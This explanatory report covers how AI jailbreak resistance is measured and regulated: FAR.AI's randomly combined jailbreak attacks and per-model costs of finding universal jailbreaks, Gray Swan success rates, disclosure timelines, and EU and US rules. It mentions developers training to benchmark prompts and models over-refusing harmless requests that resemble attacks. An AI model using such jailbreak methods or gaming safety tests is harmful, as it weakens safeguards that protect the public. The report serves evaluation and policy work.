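None of these would tell a buyer how well a model resists harmful pictures.

### What the price of a jailbreak means

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe FAR.AI's method in full in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They tested these attacks, and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red teamer, on four leading models. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

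For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, or about one in 16. The price is roughly what an attacker would spend trying combinations until one worked.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
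| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The comparison looks fairly reliable. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automated judges had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts of successful attacks are more likely to be too low than too high.

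The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they look. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and there are more than 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to work better on well-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged access, found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round it had completed by launch.

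Before publishing these results, FAR.AI gave the affected companies an unredacted report. It also withheld some details of the successful jailbreaks from publication. But it tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and published on 29 July, so Grok's developer had at most 16 days to respond to those results, much less than the 45 to 60 days common for serious flaws. FAR.AI also published costs for each model in each subject, the kind of detail that MLCommons withholds.

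That detail could help an attacker choose a model. FAR.AI's best defence is that every weakness belongs to a known class that rival developers already block, so the companies concerned could have acted earlier. The models are also hosted, so a fix can reach every user.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts. The standard is based on defences already in use, and passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. It suits procurement better than a ranking does, because a buyer needs to know whether a product is good enough, and even the top-ranked model may not be.

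### Grading companies instead of models

For its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Such grades are a poor guide to jailbreak resistance, because a company can have good policies and a weak filter. Google DeepMind came third of nine, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke with few resources. Evidence collection for the index also ended on 3 June 2026, six days before Fable 5 came out.

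Both July assessments are already becoming outdated. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 69% of the time with Neon and 25% of the time with Astra. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects best when the developer also detects repeated attempts and blocks the account.

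### Training to the test

Once buyers care about a benchmark score, developers have a reason to train on the test's prompts without defending against similar attacks. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no lasting value for this reason. Some benchmark designers still publish everything so that other researchers can reproduce the results.

MLCommons keeps its attacks and transformed prompts secret, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private. This makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. The 264 requests in MLCommons' version 1.0 came from a public practice set, so a developer could train on the plain versions, although it wouldn't know which attacks to expect. MLCommons plans to switch to a private set.

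Hidden tests work least well for hosted models, because sending a secret prompt to a company's server gives the company a copy. Uploading a test image similarly gives the company a complete copy of the attack. The tester can ask the company to promise not to store or train on the test, but can't easily check whether it keeps that promise.

Generating new tests avoids some of this. FAR.AI can draw a fresh sample from its enormous set of combinations for each test, so memorising an old sample would help only if the model learned something general from it. A model trained on the whole published list of techniques would probably become more resistant to all of them, which is roughly the purpose of the test. It might also start refusing harmless requests that look like attacks. Artificial Analysis accounts for this by including harmless requests in its score, and MLCommons may in future test separately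 whether a model refuses the form of an attack or its content.

Secrecy also prevents readers from checking a test themselves. A sensible compromise is to retire each test set after a fixed period, publish the parts that are no longer dangerous, and let outside auditors see the current one.

### An ISO standard in progress

Standards bodies could settle some of these questions for everyone. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard that would cover benchmarking and red teaming. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says the project began on 12 September 2025.

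MLCommons took part in a joint expert contribution to the project on responsible disclosure. Such contributions are proposals that the working group may change or drop. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* listed the document at stage 20.00, which is for newly registered projects, with a draft from the working group. It still needed review and approval before publication.

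The title limits the document to "prompt-based text-to-text systems", so it won't directly cover images or audio even when it is finished. Its disclosure rules might still carry over, because a sensible notice period depends more on how long a fix takes than on whether the attack used text or images. The document will be a technical specification, so adoption will be voluntary for companies unless a contract or law refers to it.

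Until then, Goel and colleagues point to two older standards from conventional software security, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosing vulnerabilities and ISO/IEC 30111 on handling them.

### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing for the most powerful models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required their providers to:

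- evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The reference to standardised tools could give benchmarks legal weight, since a test that most experts accept could come to represent the state of the art. Article 55 doesn't distinguish between kinds of input, so testing should cover images wherever they add to a systemic risk. But there are few established image tests for providers to use. Many of the small vision-language models in academic studies also fall far below the computing threshold.

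An outside jailbreak report doesn't by itself trigger a provider's duty to report a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A tester who obtains weapons instructions and sends them only to the developer has caused none of these. The report is still relevant to the provider's duty to assess and reduce risk, because the provider now knows that a safeguard fails.

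The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories must also update their risk report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for calling the risk acceptable. A jailbreak that only produces rude memes wouldn't meet that test, but a universal jailbreak for biological weapons easily could.

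Signatories to the code also promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the systemic risk. Unlike a bounty agreement with no end date, the code limits the delay, and its limit is close to the 45 days that CERT/CC set in 2000.

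The promise may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account, because the code mainly concerns evaluators who have been given access by the company. The code also binds only companies that sign it. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### High-risk systems and the nudification ban

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems will have to resist inputs designed to make a model fail, and their providers will have to report serious incidents. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a jailbreak report about such a system triggers no duty under these rules, though other laws may apply.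 Even afterwards, a jailbreak that caused no harm would probably not count as a serious incident.

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It is the EU rule most directly concerned with harmful images.

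A ban on a product doesn't require companies to answer reports, so a finder shouldn't expect a jailbreak report to start a legal deadline. But the report could become evidence. If a tester tells a company that its image generator readily undresses people, and the company does nothing, the company will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. How much this matters will depend on how regulators treat general image generators that people misuse, rather than apps built for the purpose. The ban doesn't give testers permission to make such pictures.

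### The voluntary framework in the United States

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because the framework is voluntary, it does not require developers to test for image attacks or pass on jailbreak reports from outside.

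The framework has been less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. The Fable 5 case showed that a jailbreak report can lead to export controls within days, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in all but name. A developer therefore has good reason to take a serious report to the government early, even though the framework doesn't require it.

In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials wouldn't disclose details of the framework. Without those details, outside researchers who find a jailbreak can't tell whether the government's tests include images, whether officials want reports from the public, or what kind of finding would lead officials to restrict a model.
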